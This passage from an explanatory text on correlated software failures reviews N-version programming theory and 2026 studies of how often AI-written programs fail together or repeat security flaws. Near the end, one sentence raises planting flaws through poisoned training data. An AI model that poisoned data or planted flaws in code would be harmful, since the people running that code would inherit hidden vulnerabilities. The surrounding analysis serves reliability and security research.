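| Mean failure rate | 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.3 | 0.399% |
| Joint failure if independent | 0.00399² | 0.0016% |
| Actual joint failure | 0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.3² | 0.0901% |

The programs fail together about 57 times as often as independence predicts, even though neither author copied anything. If one program has failed, there is a 75% chance that the input was one of the hard ones, which raises the chance that the other has failed too from 0.4% to 23%.

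These numbers are invented, but the ratio isn't outlandish. For an average pair of programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment, joint failures were about 36 times as common as independence predicts. (This is higher than the tenfold figure for inputs because an input on which eight programs fail contains 28 failing pairs.)

The hard inputs also make voting less effective than it would be if programs failed independently. In the example, a vote among three programs fails 0.216% of the time, a little over half as often as a single program. With independent failures, the vote's failure rate would be 84 times lower than a single program's. Adding more programs does help, but slowly. On each hard input, 70% of possible programs are right, so the majority in a large enough vote will usually be right too. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's own examples, a single program fails on average 2 times in 10,000,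 and the aim is a failure rate below one in a billion. Five programs would be enough if failures were independent, but the vote needs 17.

Adding programs to a vote can even make it less reliable. If 60% of the programs people might write fail on an input, a single program gets it wrong 60% of the time, a majority vote among three 65% of the time, and a vote among five 68% of the time. Since most programs are wrong on that input, a larger vote is more likely to have an incorrect majority.

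All of this describes pairs drawn at random, and a particular pair can behave differently. Two programs might happen to fail on separate inputs and so never fail together. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing a coin twice and getting two heads, which doesn't show that the coin is biased.

### When two methods find different inputs hard

In the model so far, both programs come from the same population. But a project manager can require the two teams to use different programming languages or testing methods. Littlewood and Miller extended the theory to this case in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989).

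Call the two methods A and B, and give each its own difficulty, *θ*_A(*x*) and *θ*_B(*x*). On a given input, the two programs both fail with probability *θ*_A(*x*) × *θ*_B(*x*). Averaging over inputs as before gives

*P*(both fail) = (mean of *θ*_A) × (mean of *θ*_B) + covariance of *θ*_A and *θ*_B

The covariance is positive if the inputs that are hard for A tend to be hard for B. If the two methods are the same, the covariance becomes the variance, and the formula becomes Eckhardt and Lee's. Unlike a variance, the covariance can be negative, and joint failures are then rarer than if the programs failed independently.

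If the numbers stay the same as before but the 1% of inputs that are hard for B are different from the 1% that are hard for A, each method fails 0.1% of the time on the other 98%. Each program is exactly as reliable as before, but the two now fail together 0.0007% of the time, compared with 0.0016% under independence and 0.09% when the hard inputs coincide.

Littlewood and colleagues say there seems to be no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation from Knight and Leveson's data, treating groups of programs as if they came from different methods, and found it positive. They found a negative correlation in another experiment, but that experiment was rather contrived. It is safer to conclude only that if the two methods are equally reliable and their hard inputs differ at all, a pair with one program from each method should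 on average do better than two programs from the same method.

The condition about equal reliability matters because if method B is much worse than A overall, a pair of programs made with A and B can fail together more often than two made with A, even though B's mistakes are quite different. Littlewood and colleagues report that, when three programs vote, one can construct cases in which even three equally reliable methods do worse together than one method used three times.

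### Later experiments with people

*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan, Knight and colleagues, 1991) reports a larger experiment, sponsored by NASA, in which 60 programmers at four universities wrote 20 programs. Each program was written as part of an aircraft's navigation system and had to estimate acceleration from eight sensors, even when some of them failed.

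The 20 programs went through more than 900,000 test inputs, and only seven passed them all. As many as eight programs failed on the same input. A statistical test again rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently. This is the strongest answer to the critics, because Kelly was one of the researchers and the development method was close to the one used at UCLA. Voting was still worthwhile, since according to Knight and Leveson's reply, single programs failed 0.6% of the time on average and votes among three failed 0.02%, a 30-fold improvement.

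*Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* reports less worrying faults in its tests of 20 separately written programs. The testers found 61 distinct faults. Only seven were similar across programs, though some of those affected as many as 14 programs. Most of the seven were trivial and easy to catch with proper testing. The two difficult ones came from ambiguities in the specification.

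In 2002, researchers in Hong Kong gave a corrected version of NASA's specification to 34 teams of four undergraduates. In *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, Cai, Lyu and Vouk ran the finished programs on 100,000 inputs. Thirty programs never failed, and the other four failed 4,731 times in total, with 57 joint failures. Given their separate failure rates, about 63 joint failures would be expected if the programs failed independently, so this looks like the result supporters of N-version programming had hoped for.

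However, the total combines pairs of programs with different results. All 57 joint failures involve one poor program, whose programmers had typed in the answers to particular test cases instead of computing them. It failed together with a second program 25 times, although only about eight joint failures would be expected if the programs failed independently. It failed together with a third program 32 times, close to the expected 37. The second and third never failed together, although about 17 joint failures would be expected. Four programs are too few to tell whether this is a general pattern or luck.

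Cai and colleagues also calculate that a vote among three programs would be about 15,000 times as reliable as one program. This seems to be a mistake. They divide the 57 joint failures by the number of possible groups of three, but each pair of programs belongs to 32 such groups, so each joint failure would cause 32 different votes to fail. Correcting for this gives an improvement of about 460-fold, which is still much better than in the earlier experiments.

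One reason may be that every program had to pass the same acceptance test of about 1,200 cases, whereas Knight and Leveson had deliberately avoided a common test. A common test removes the shared mistakes it can detect from all the programs, but it also misses the same things in all of them. One Hong Kong program passed the acceptance test and then failed on 2.8% of the later inputs, which would have been almost impossible if the two sets of inputs had been alike. It failed only in exceptional conditions, when several sensors were out of action.

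The Hong Kong students worked 17 years after the NASA programmers, on another continent and in another programming language, yet they made some of the same mistakes before acceptance. Eleven NASA teams forgot to cut the sensor readings down to 12 bits, and so did four of the Hong Kong teams. The display produced the most shared mistakes in both experiments, although it was among the easiest parts of the program. Cai and colleagues suspect that programmers didn't take it seriously enough. So an input can be "difficult" in Eckhardt and Lee's sense simply because people tend to overlook it.

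A few dozen programs give only a rough idea of how difficult each input is. If 1% of the programs people might write would fail on an input, there is a 76% chance that none of 27 programs will fail on it. Van der Meulen and Revilla later studied tens of thousands of programs that people had submitted to programming contests, enough to estimate the difficulty of individual inputs directly.

### One model in place of many authors

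Eckhardt and Lee's formula can also apply to programs written by an AI model. The population is then all the programs the model might write for a specification, and *θ*(*x*) is the share of them that fail on input *x*. Separate runs of the model, with no shared files or notes, fit the assumption of independent draws fairly well. The formula then implies that, unless every input is equally difficult for the model, two of its programs will on average fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

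The size of the effect found with 27 students doesn't carry over to programs written by one model. Littlewood and colleagues stress that difficulty depends on how people develop the programs, and replacing the students with a model is a large change. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of programmer, and each kind always mishandles a different 1% of inputs. Two programmers picked at random are the same kind one time in ten, so on average their programs fail together on 0.1% of inputs. If one model writes both programs and always mishandles just one of those groups of inputs, each program still fails on 1% of inputs, but they now fail together on all of that 1%, ten times as often as before.

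This example is extreme because real models vary from run to run. A model could also be better than the students at the inputs they commonly got wrong, such as three points in a line. It would then have a lower failure rate and perhaps fewer joint failures, however correlated its programs' failures were. Only measurement can show which effect is larger, so researchers repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with coding agents in 2026.

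The prompt is also part of the process. When a student's question exposed a general flaw in the specification, Knight and Leveson sent the answer to all 27 students. If the wholesaler's prompt says "within 30 days" without saying from when, a model that asks will expose the gap, but one that doesn't will have to guess, and may well guess the same way every time.

The experiments also differ from the wholesaler's case because they used many programs for one job, while each of the wholesaler's 100 programs does a different job. An invoice program and a stock program never receive the same input, but they run on the same day. Littlewood and Miller's formula can be extended to this case if *x* stands for a day, *θ*_A for the share of the generator's possible invoice programs that fail on that day, and *θ*_B for the same share of its possible stock programs.

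Suppose both shares are 0.1% on ordinary days and 50% on a leap day, which comes once in 1,461 days. Each program then fails on about 0.13% of days, and the two fail together about 96 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. More than 99% of joint failures fall on leap days. If the wholesaler compared the two programs day by day throughout October, it would see no sign of the correlation.

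## Measuring joint failure in programs written by AI models

In June and July 2026, three groups of researchers published measurements of how often AI-written programs fail together. All three followed the outline of Knight and Leveson's experiment, with AI models in place of the students. They screened out programs that plainly didn't work, ran the rest on the same inputs, and compared the failure vectors with what would be expected if the programs failed independently.

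### Comparing failure vectors

Suppose the wholesaler asks its model for two refund programs instead of one, and runs both on 100 old returns with known answers. Program A gets 10 wrong and program B gets 8 wrong. If B's failures had nothing to do with A's, B would fail on about 8% of the 10 returns that A got wrong, or 0.8 of a return. In general, if the programs fail *F*_A and *F*_B of *T* tests, the expected overlap is

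*E* = *F*_A × *F*_B / *T*

Now suppose the two programs actually share six failures. A *z-score* shows how surprising this is. It divides the excess over *E* by the standard deviation that the overlap would have by chance. If *O* is the observed overlap,

*z* = (*O* − *E*) / √[*F*_A *F*_B (*T* − *F*_A)(*T* − *F*_B) / (*T*²(*T* − 1))]

The standard deviation is 0.82, so *z* is about 6.4. If the programs failed independently, *z* would rarely exceed 2, and the exact chance of six or more shared failures would be about 5 in a million.

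A *z*-score also depends on the number of tests. Two programs with identical failure vectors score √(*T* − 1), which is 3 for ten tests and about 32 for a thousand. Dividing *z* by √(*T* − 1) removes this effect and gives the ordinary correlation coefficient, which is 0.64 for the two refund programs.

For a larger set of programs, Knight and Leveson counted the inputs on which at least two failed. If program *i* fails with probability *p*ᵢ and the failures are independent, the chance *P*₀ that none fails is the product of all the (1 − *p*ᵢ). The chance *P*₁ that exactly one fails is the sum, over all programs, of *p*ᵢ times the chance that all the others succeed. The expected number of inputs with a joint failure is then

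*T* × (1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁)

For the two refund programs, *P*₀ is 0.828 and *P*₁ is 0.164, so the answer is again 0.8.

### A million inputs for 48 programs

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's missile-interceptor specification to 23 AI models, run through five coding agents. Claude Code ran five of Anthropic's models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Codex ran five versions of OpenAI's GPT-5, up to GPT-5.4, and Google's agent ran five Gemini models, up to a preview of 3.1 Pro. Cursor ran its own Composer 2 and 2.5, and OpenCode ran six Qwen and Gemma models. Each model wrote the program once each in Python, Rust and Pascal, which should have produced 69 programs.

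Twelve of the 69 attempts produced no usable program, five programs crashed immediately, and four gave a wrong answer on at least one of the 200 screening cases. The other 48 ran on the same million random inputs. Of these, 27 never failed, a much higher proportion than the six of 27 in the students' experiment. But on 429 inputs at least two programs failed, compared with an expected 115 if the programs had failed independently. The *z*-score is 29.2, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

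Most of the joint failures come from one mistake in geometry. Two of the specification's 15 conditions depend on whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given radius. To check this, a program needs the smallest circle that contains all three points. Many programs instead computed the circumcircle, which passes through all three. The two circles are the same if the triangle formed by the points has no angle over 90 degrees. Otherwise, the smallest circle has the longest side as its diameter, and the circumcircle can be much larger.

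The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the specification allows a radius of 6, a program that mistakenly uses the circumcircle reports that the points don't fit when they do.

Ron and colleagues found the circle mistake in all three languages and in programs from several agents, and they give an example in Pascal by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The mistake was avoidable, since none of the 11 accepted programs from Codex failed on any input. In their conclusion, they trace the joint failures to weaknesses in the specification, but the circle mistake is an error in geometry. Their explanation seems to fit only a rarer mistake in programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro. These programs compared an angle with a limit in a way that gives different answers in borderline cases, much as four of the students had done with cosines.

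*Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software engineering blog Shape of Code, recounts the joint failures and finds 424 to 426 within each language, where Ron and colleagues have 419. The expected numbers are 57 or fewer in both counts. The post notes that the normal approximation behind the *z*-score is poor when failures are very rare, but the gap between observed and expected failures is far too large for this to matter.

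### What voting gained

Ron and colleagues then tested every possible set of three programs from the 48, 17,296 sets in all, with each set voting on the output. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a set of three, and 11,844 of the sets never failed. The researchers call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

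The breakdown that follows is an inference from their published totals, not a result they report. Suppose that 18 of the 48 programs contain the circle mistake and that all 18 fail on the same 419 inputs. A vote among three then fails on those inputs if at least two of its members are among the 18. There are 153 ways to pick two of the 18 and 30 ways to pick the third member from the other programs. There are also 816 ways to pick all three from the 18. The total is

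153 × 30 + 816 = 5,406

Since 11,844 of the 17,296 votes never failed, 5,452 failed at least once, and this family would account for 99% of them. That leaves 46, which is exactly the number of votes that include any given pair of programs. This suggests that two more programs share a different mistake, probably the one with angles. If that pair fails together on ten inputs, the joint failures total 429 and the average for a vote is 131, both of which match the published figures.

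The published counts of identical failure vectors are also consistent with this. They imply that 16 programs failed on exactly the same inputs, eight in Rust and four each in Python and Pascal. The other two programs in the family failed on those 419 inputs and on others.

One of these two programs failed 10,469 times, more than any other, and accounts for 56% of all single-program failures. No other program failed on the 10,050 inputs outside the shared 419, so voting always removes those failures. Without this outlier, the average single program would fail 173 times and the average vote 123 times, so voting would remove 29% of failures instead of 66%.

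An easier way to remove such an outlier is to lengthen the screening test from 200 cases to 1,000. The outlier had about a 12% chance of passing 200 cases, but almost no chance of passing 1,000. A program with only the circle mistake would pass 1,000 cases 66% of the time, so the longer test would leave most of the family in place.

Comparing these figures with those for the students' programs shows whether one kind of author was safer than the other:

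| Average failures per million inputs | Students' programs | AI-written programs |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 702 | 387 |
| Both programs of a pair | 13 | 57 |
| Vote among three | 37 | 131 |

Individual AI-written programs were more reliable than the students' programs, but their failures coincided more often relative to what independence predicts. For an average pair of AI-written programs, joint failures were about 550 times as common as independence predicts, compared with 36 times for the students' programs. The joint-failure counts show a smaller excess for the AI models, at 3.7 times the expected number compared with ten times for the students. But those counts give no extra weight to inputs on which many programs fail, and the outlier raises the expected number from about 31 to 115.

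These large numbers depend heavily on one mistake involving the two circle conditions. If the specification had left those conditions out, the 48 programs might have failed together on only about ten inputs in a million. Testing a million inputs shows precisely how often this mistake matters, but gives almost no information about how many tasks are likely to cause a similar one.

The same problem can make joint failures look too rare. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) describes a test in which several models looked up hazard codes for chemicals. If failures were independent, two of the models should have failed together about three times, but they never did. However, the test covered only seven substances. One model failed on one of them and the other on three, so the chance that they would have no failed substance in common was 4 in 7, regardless of the number of runs.

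### Twelve models on 224 problems

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used many more tasks and far fewer inputs. They began with 1,651 programming-contest problems and kept 224, after discarding those that were too easy, too hard or too short, and six that allowed several right answers. Each of 12 models wrote five programs for every combination of five programming languages and three prompt styles, for a total of 900 programs per problem.

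The models were GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-OSS 120B, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, and six smaller models from the Qwen, Gemma, Ministral and DeepSeek-Coder families. Each problem had ten ordinary tests and an average of about 21 edge cases, such as the largest allowed input. About 41% of the programs failed a screening test of three basic cases, 40% passed every test, and the remaining 19% passed the screening but failed a later test.

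On the ordinary tests, pairs of programs with at least one failure each had an average *z*-score of 2.04, and 66% of pairs overlapped significantly more than independence predicts. On edge cases, the average rose to 3.39 and the share to 72%. Nogueira and colleagues conclude that failures become more correlated on difficult inputs. They may be right, but much of the rise in *z* probably comes from using 21 tests instead of ten. With ten tests, *z* can't exceed 3, so an average of 2.04 corresponds to a correlation coefficient of about 0.7, compared with a little under 0.8 for an average of 3.39 on 21 tests.

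Comparing same-model pairs with different-model pairs avoids this problem, because both are run on the same tests. On ordinary tests, two programs by the same model scored 0.36 higher than two by different models. On edge cases the gap was 0.78, and for GPT-OSS it was 1.47. So a model's own programs resemble each other more when the inputs are hard.

To measure the cost of this correlation, the researchers simulated votes among three and five programs. A vote counted as correct only if it gave the right answer on every test for a problem. They then calculated the *redundancy effectiveness*, which is the share of the gain possible under independence that voting actually achieved:

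(reliability of the vote − average reliability of its members) / (reliability under independence − average reliability of its members)

For example, suppose single programs solve 88% of problems, and a vote among several solves 90% but would solve 93% if their failures were independent. Voting has then gained two of the five possible percentage points, a ratio of 0.4. The measured ratio averaged 0.43 for three programs. Their vote raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.90, and a vote among five raised it only to 0.91.

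| Share of the possible gain, three programs | Same for all three | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Using different models made the most difference. With one model, the share fell from 0.27 for three programs to 0.24 for five, so asking the same model for more versions didn't raise the share to the level reached with different models. Changing the prompt hardly mattered. The researchers tried a plain request, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. Failures overlapped almost equally whether the programs were written with the same style of prompt or different styles.

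How different two programs look is a poor guide to whether they will fail together. Python programs had less text and structure in common than programs in C, C++ or Java, but their failures overlapped more than in any other language. A company that compared its programs' source code could therefore wrongly conclude that they were diverse.

Failure vectors can make mistakes look more varied than they are. Nogueira and colleagues read roughly 650 faulty programs for 15 of the problems. In one problem, 34 programs had 16 different failure vectors, but most of them came from a single error. The task was to work out how values on a grid are connected, and the programs used only overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignored where the values were. In another problem, 254 programs were too slow for large inputs. Four models wrote 209 of them, and the strongest models never made that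 mistake.

Of the results in the three studies, the 0.27 for a single model is closest to the wholesaler's situation, although the wholesaler's programs do different jobs. Ron and colleagues ran each combination of model and language only once, so they could not measure how much one model varies from run to run.

### Human-written and AI-written programs in pairs

Unlike the other two groups, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, had a large collection of programs that people had written before AI models could help them. The programs came from an online programming contest site that Van der Meulen and Revilla had used for their earlier work. Almeida's group chose three small mathematical tasks and had 14 models write up to 24,800 programs for each task. Five of the models were commercial: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini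 3.1 Pro, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.1 Codex mini. Anyone can download and run the other nine, which include several versions of Qwen and Mistral.

They looked at pairs of programs where the system fails only if both fail. This suits the two frost alarms, where one working alarm is enough. It suits refunds less well, because if two programs disagree about a refund, somebody still has to find out which is right.

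Their measure is the *reliability improvement ratio*:

*R* = average failure rate of single programs / average rate at which both programs in a pair fail

If a single program fails once in 1,000 times and both programs in a pair fail once in 50,000, *R* is 50. If failures were independent, both would fail once in a million times and *R* would be 1,000. With independent failures, *R* equals one divided by the failure rate of a single program, so it rises as programs get better, and a large measured *R* can still be far below it.

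To see how *R* changes with quality, Almeida and colleagues discarded the worst programs step by step until the average failure rate reached a chosen level. Some of their results are:

| Task and average failure rate of one program | *R* if independent | Two human-written | Two AI-written | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1, one in 10,000 | 10,000 | 168 | 3,345 | 6,342 |
| Factovisors, one in 100,000 | 100,000 | 212 | 119 | 407 |

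In both cases, a human-written program paired with an AI-written one did better than two human-written or two AI-written programs. This held in almost all the comparisons. In some versions of the 3n+1 comparison, the mixed pairs even did better than they would have if their failures were independent, which Littlewood and Miller had shown to be possible when different inputs are hard for each method. For Factovisors, even the best kind of pair fell short of the result expected under independence by a factor of about 250. In the remaining task, Factors and Factorials, two human-written programs did better than two AI-written ones at a failure rate of one in 100,000, with an *R* of 2,093 against 1,206.

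Human-written and AI-written programs can differ in where they fail, as they did on the 3n+1 task, in which a program receives two whole numbers and examines every number between them. On 3,725 of the 5,000 tests, human-written programs failed about 43% of the time, whereas commercial models' programs failed only about 2.5% of the time. Almeida and colleagues don't give a reason, but 3,725 is exactly the number of tests in which the first number is larger than the second. Many people probably assumed that the smaller number would come first. The downloadable models' programs also did badly on these tests, so not every AI model avoids this oversight.

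This oversight can't explain the values in the table, because a program with it fails most of the tests and would be among the first to be discarded. The remaining pools contain very few faulty programs. With 5,000 tests, the lowest measurable failure rate above zero is one in 5,000, so in a pool with an average of one in 100,000, at least 95% of the programs must pass every test. *R* then depends on whether the few faulty ones happen to fail on the same tests. One pairing of human-written programs with those of downloadable models reached an *R* of 2.9 million, compared with the 100,000 expected if failures were independent, and the researchers call that value deceptive.

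Without this selection, the gains are much smaller. Mixed pairs had an *R* of about 2.3 for 3n+1, 8.2 for Factors and Factorials, and 15.2 for Factovisors. These figures barely changed with the models' *temperature*, which controls how random their output is. A higher temperature did make pairs of AI-written programs fail together less often in two of the three tasks, but it also produced more programs that didn't work at all. For Factovisors, the number of usable programs fell from 3,723 at the lowest temperature to 1,964 at the highest.

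The wholesaler's October trial resembles a mixed pair, because a mistake goes unnoticed only if the program and the employee both make it. The results of Almeida and colleagues suggest that this is a better check than having a similar program do the job again. The protection ends in November, when the employee stops doing the job.

### Why the three studies disagree

All three groups found that AI-written programs usually fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. They disagree about how much redundancy helps, and especially about whether using different programming languages helps.

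| | Ron and colleagues | Nogueira and colleagues | Almeida and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1 | 224 | 3 |
| Tests per task | 1,000,000 | about 31 | 99 or 5,000 |
| Models | 23 | 12 | 14 |
| The system fails if | two of three fail | most of three or five fail | both of two fail |
| Benefit of mixing languages | little | modest | often large |

Part of the disagreement about redundancy comes from how the programs are combined. On the 419 inputs that trigger the circle mistake, a single program is wrong 37.5% of the time. In a random pair, both programs are wrong about 14% of the time, but a vote among three is wrong about 31% of the time. The same programs would look much better under the rule Almeida and colleagues used, as long as somebody could always recognize the right answer.

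The effect of using different languages probably depends on which mistakes remain after screening. A model that uses the wrong circle will use it in Rust as well as in Python. But a number too large for its storage may cause a failure in C and not in Python, which allows whole numbers of any size. Almeida and colleagues report an *R* of 44,378 for pairs of AI-written programs in C++ and Java on the 3n+1 task, more than twice what independence predicts, and argue that a different language leads a model to construct the logic differently. That is possible, but a few faults peculiar to one language could also produce this figure, because at least 75% of the programs in the pools behind it are perfect. The 224 problems, where the benefit was modest, are a better basis for a general estimate.

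The checker can also create joint failures. In Factors and Factorials, the commercial models' programs had high failure rates on 98 of the 99 tests, although most people's programs passed. Almeida and colleagues suspect that the models got the exact layout of the output wrong. *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (2025) reports the same kind of problem in a widely used set of programming tasks, where several models made reasonable guesses about vague instructions and then failed very strict tests. A wrong layout is a real failure if another program has to read the output, but it may not matter if an employee reads it.

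### The dispute over baselines

So far, "more often than independence predicts" has meant more often than if each program's failures were scattered at random over the inputs. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue that this is one of many reasonable baselines and that the choice of baseline can determine the result.

They reanalyzed the answers of 72 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and those of 451 models to another 11,994. With baselines that allow only for each model's overall accuracy, the models agreed far more than expected. Jo and colleagues then allowed questions to differ in difficulty as well. They used a standard method from educational testing, in which the chance that model *j* answers question *i* correctly is

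*σ*(*a*ᵢ*θ*ⱼ + *d*ᵢ)

Here *θ*ⱼ is the model's ability, *d*ᵢ describes how easy the question is, *a*ᵢ describes how strongly the answer depends on ability, and *σ* turns the result into a probability. With this baseline, the excess agreement mostly disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

The result also depends on which models are compared. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, they found almost no excess agreement, because the calculation treats a question that every model gets wrong as hard. When they added other companies' models that got such questions right, the excess agreement among OpenAI's models reappeared. Monoculture is therefore hardest to measure when the models being compared share the most errors. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

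In the interceptor experiment, for example, 18 of the 48 programs fail on each of the 419 inputs, by the inference above, so the difficulty of those inputs is 18/48, or 0.375. If two programs each had this chance of failing independently, both would fail 14.1% of the time. In the actual data, both programs fail in 13.6% of pairs. The 550-fold excess disappears when the baseline includes difficulty. This is Eckhardt and Lee's explanation of joint failure in another form.

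The cause of the shared failures matters less to someone deciding whether to deploy the programs. The 18 programs fail on the same 419 inputs whether the inputs are hard or the models are alike. Losses depend on how often the programs fail together, which can be measured without a baseline.

The choice of baseline matters more when deciding what to do about shared failures. If a question is hard for every model, adding a second model won't help, but if it is hard only for one company's models, adding another company's model may. Telling these cases apart requires a baseline that includes models likely to differ. Jo and colleagues recommend choosing a few baselines in advance for stated reasons, checking whether the conclusion holds under all of them, and investigating if it doesn't. In their larger set of models, they found two clusters that corresponded more closely to the models' developers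 than to their capabilities, and concluded that some monoculture was real.

Difficulty alone is also a weak explanation when models give the same wrong answer, because a hard question usually has many wrong answers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses data compression to measure how similar the outputs of 38 models are as raw text. Models with more similar outputs tended to fail together on ten sets of questions, even after adjustment for ability and similarity of meaning. Groups of models chosen for dissimilar outputs also settled on the same wrong answer less often than other equally capable groups.

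Programs written by AI models also tend to share mistakes. *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair* (2025) calls this the "popularity trap", because choosing the most common solution can then mean choosing a common mistake. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), programs from four models behaved identically on 147 of 164 problems, and 95.2% of these unanimous solutions were correct. On the other 17 problems, the most common solution was correct only 52.9% of the time. Disagreement was therefore a useful warning, but the percentages imply that seven of the 15 wrong solutions had full agreement and so came with no warning.

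### Newer models

The models in these three studies were already becoming outdated when the results came out. Nogueira and colleagues left out the largest models, partly because of their cost, and some of those they did test date from 2024. Ron and colleagues used the most capable set of models, and more than half of their accepted programs never failed. A stronger model might make no mistakes on the interceptor task, and a repeat of the experiment would then need a harder specification to measure joint failure.

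No one seems to have done such a repeat with newer models yet. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It tested whether four leading combinations of model and coding agent could write software and a mathematical proof that the software meets its specification. The best combination fully solved 27 of 43 projects, and ten were not solved by any of the four. This again suggests that the same tasks are hard for different models. However, a missing proof is easy to notice, so these failures are less dangerous than a hidden defect.

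Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026), in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, tested a newer model on ordinary software. They used Claude Opus 4.8 to write new versions of ten standard Linux programs from their manuals, with a person settling any unclear points, and then ran both the new and the existing human-written versions on large numbers of random inputs. The AI-written versions were usually at least as reliable as the human-written ones. They had fewer memory errors but were more likely to hang, for example in an infinite loop. Shafique and colleagues made only one AI-written version of each program, so they could not measure whether two versions fail on the same inputs. If the hangs come from a tendency of the model, that tendency could also affect programs that do different jobs, which an experiment using the same specification for every program would not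 detect.

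## Checking whether a model repeats a flaw across unrelated programs

The wholesaler's 100 programs do different jobs, so nobody can run them all on the same inputs and compare their failure vectors. But researchers can look for the same kind of mistake in programs with different purposes. Most have looked for security mistakes, because tools already exist to scan code for them.

If one event could trigger a flaw in every program that has it, just counting those programs is useful. If a mistake, such as showing customer records to any stranger who asks, appears in either all 100 of a model's programs or none of them, carefully checking one program would be enough to tell which.

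### Why a model repeats a flaw

AI models learn to program largely from published code, including its mistakes. *Eradicating the Unseen* (2025) examines a flawed pattern, common in public code, that can let outsiders reach files they should not see. When the researchers asked several popular chatbots for code of this kind, 76 of 80 samples had the flaw. When they asked for secure code from the start, 56 of 80 still had it. When they asked the chatbots to secure the code they had already written, 42 samples still had the flaw.

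When a request leaves details open, a model also tends to fill them in in similar ways. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, collected 9,041 applications in which AI agents had written at least 90% of the code. About 96% were web applications, and most relied on the same few tools, such as React and Vite. A defect in one of those tools could affect thousands of the applications even if the model had made no mistake. Generated applications can also share passwords and keys. In 2025, the security company Invicti found the same "secret" key in 1,182 of about 20,000 generated applications.

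Deng and colleagues then audited 200 of the applications that were in public use. AI agents searched for vulnerabilities, and two of the researchers checked each one by hand. They confirmed 1,186, and 91% of the applications had at least one. In 64%, some visitors could see or do things that they shouldn't have been able to. More than half of the vulnerabilities broke a security rule that the user hadn't stated, such as checking a visitor's permission on the server before sending a record. An application often works without such a check, so its owner could use it without noticing the problem.

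The platform around the model can also add flaws. If it creates every database with the access rules switched off, each application starts unprotected, whichever model writes the code. According to The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* (2026), this is the default on Bolt.new, a service that builds applications from written descriptions.

Someone could plant a flaw by slipping examples of it into a model's training data, much as a tampered compiler can add a flaw to every program it builds.

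### Predicting flaws from a model's earlier programs

If a model repeats its mistakes, someone who has studied enough of its programs should be able to guess the flaws in a new one. Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,050 web applications written by six models: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Cursor's Composer and xAI's Grok Code. Of these, 900 were online shops, internal company tools, social media sites, blogs and dashboards. The other 150 were smaller applications from a second set of tasks.

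The researchers used two scanners, CodeQL and Semgrep, to search the code for known security weaknesses. They linked each finding to one of 59 user-visible features, such as logging in, searching or uploading a file. From these links they built a profile of each model, listing the findings that tended to come with each feature. They then used the profiles to predict what the scanners would find in new applications, based only on the visible features.

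With CodeQL, the profiles correctly predicted at least one finding in 69.4% of the test applications, compared with 10.1% for random guessing with the same number of guesses. With Semgrep, the figures were 72.5% and 20.3%. The profiles made only about five predictions per application for CodeQL and eight for Semgrep, so their success didn't come from listing every possible finding.

However, someone who always guessed the most common findings would also beat random guessing, without knowing anything about features. Kordonsky and colleagues partly addressed this by removing the three most common findings from the Semgrep test. The profiles still succeeded in 63.6% of applications, compared with 18.3% for random guesses. This objection matters less to the wholesaler than to someone interested in prediction, because a finding that most programs have is still a shared flaw, even though that makes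 it easy to guess.

The 69.4% also seems to leave out applications with no CodeQL findings. The six models wrote 150 applications for this test, but the published margin of error fits 68 successes out of 98. The other 52 presumably had no findings to predict. If they are included, about 45% of the new applications had at least one of the predicted findings.

The result that bears most directly on the wholesaler comes from profiles that left out one type of application. For example, a profile built without any dashboards had to predict the findings in dashboards. The table gives the share of applications with at least one correct prediction under CodeQL, averaged over the five types:

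| Model | Profile includes the same type | Profile built from other types only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 81% |
| Composer | 78% | 75% |
| Grok Code | 77% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60% | 57% |

Leaving out the type lowered the figures by only two to six percentage points, so most of what the profiles captured did not depend on the application's purpose. The differences between models mean little, because each figure in the middle column is an average of five results, each based on at most five applications.

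Five of the six published profiles include the same flaw, a missing limit on how many requests a visitor can make in a given time. The profile for Claude Opus 4.5 lists it for 15 of 22 features, from password resets to order tracking. Without such a limit, somebody can keep guessing passwords or send so many requests that the application stops responding. A flood of requests could therefore trigger the same failure in programs that do quite different jobs.

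### One-off mistakes and repeated ones

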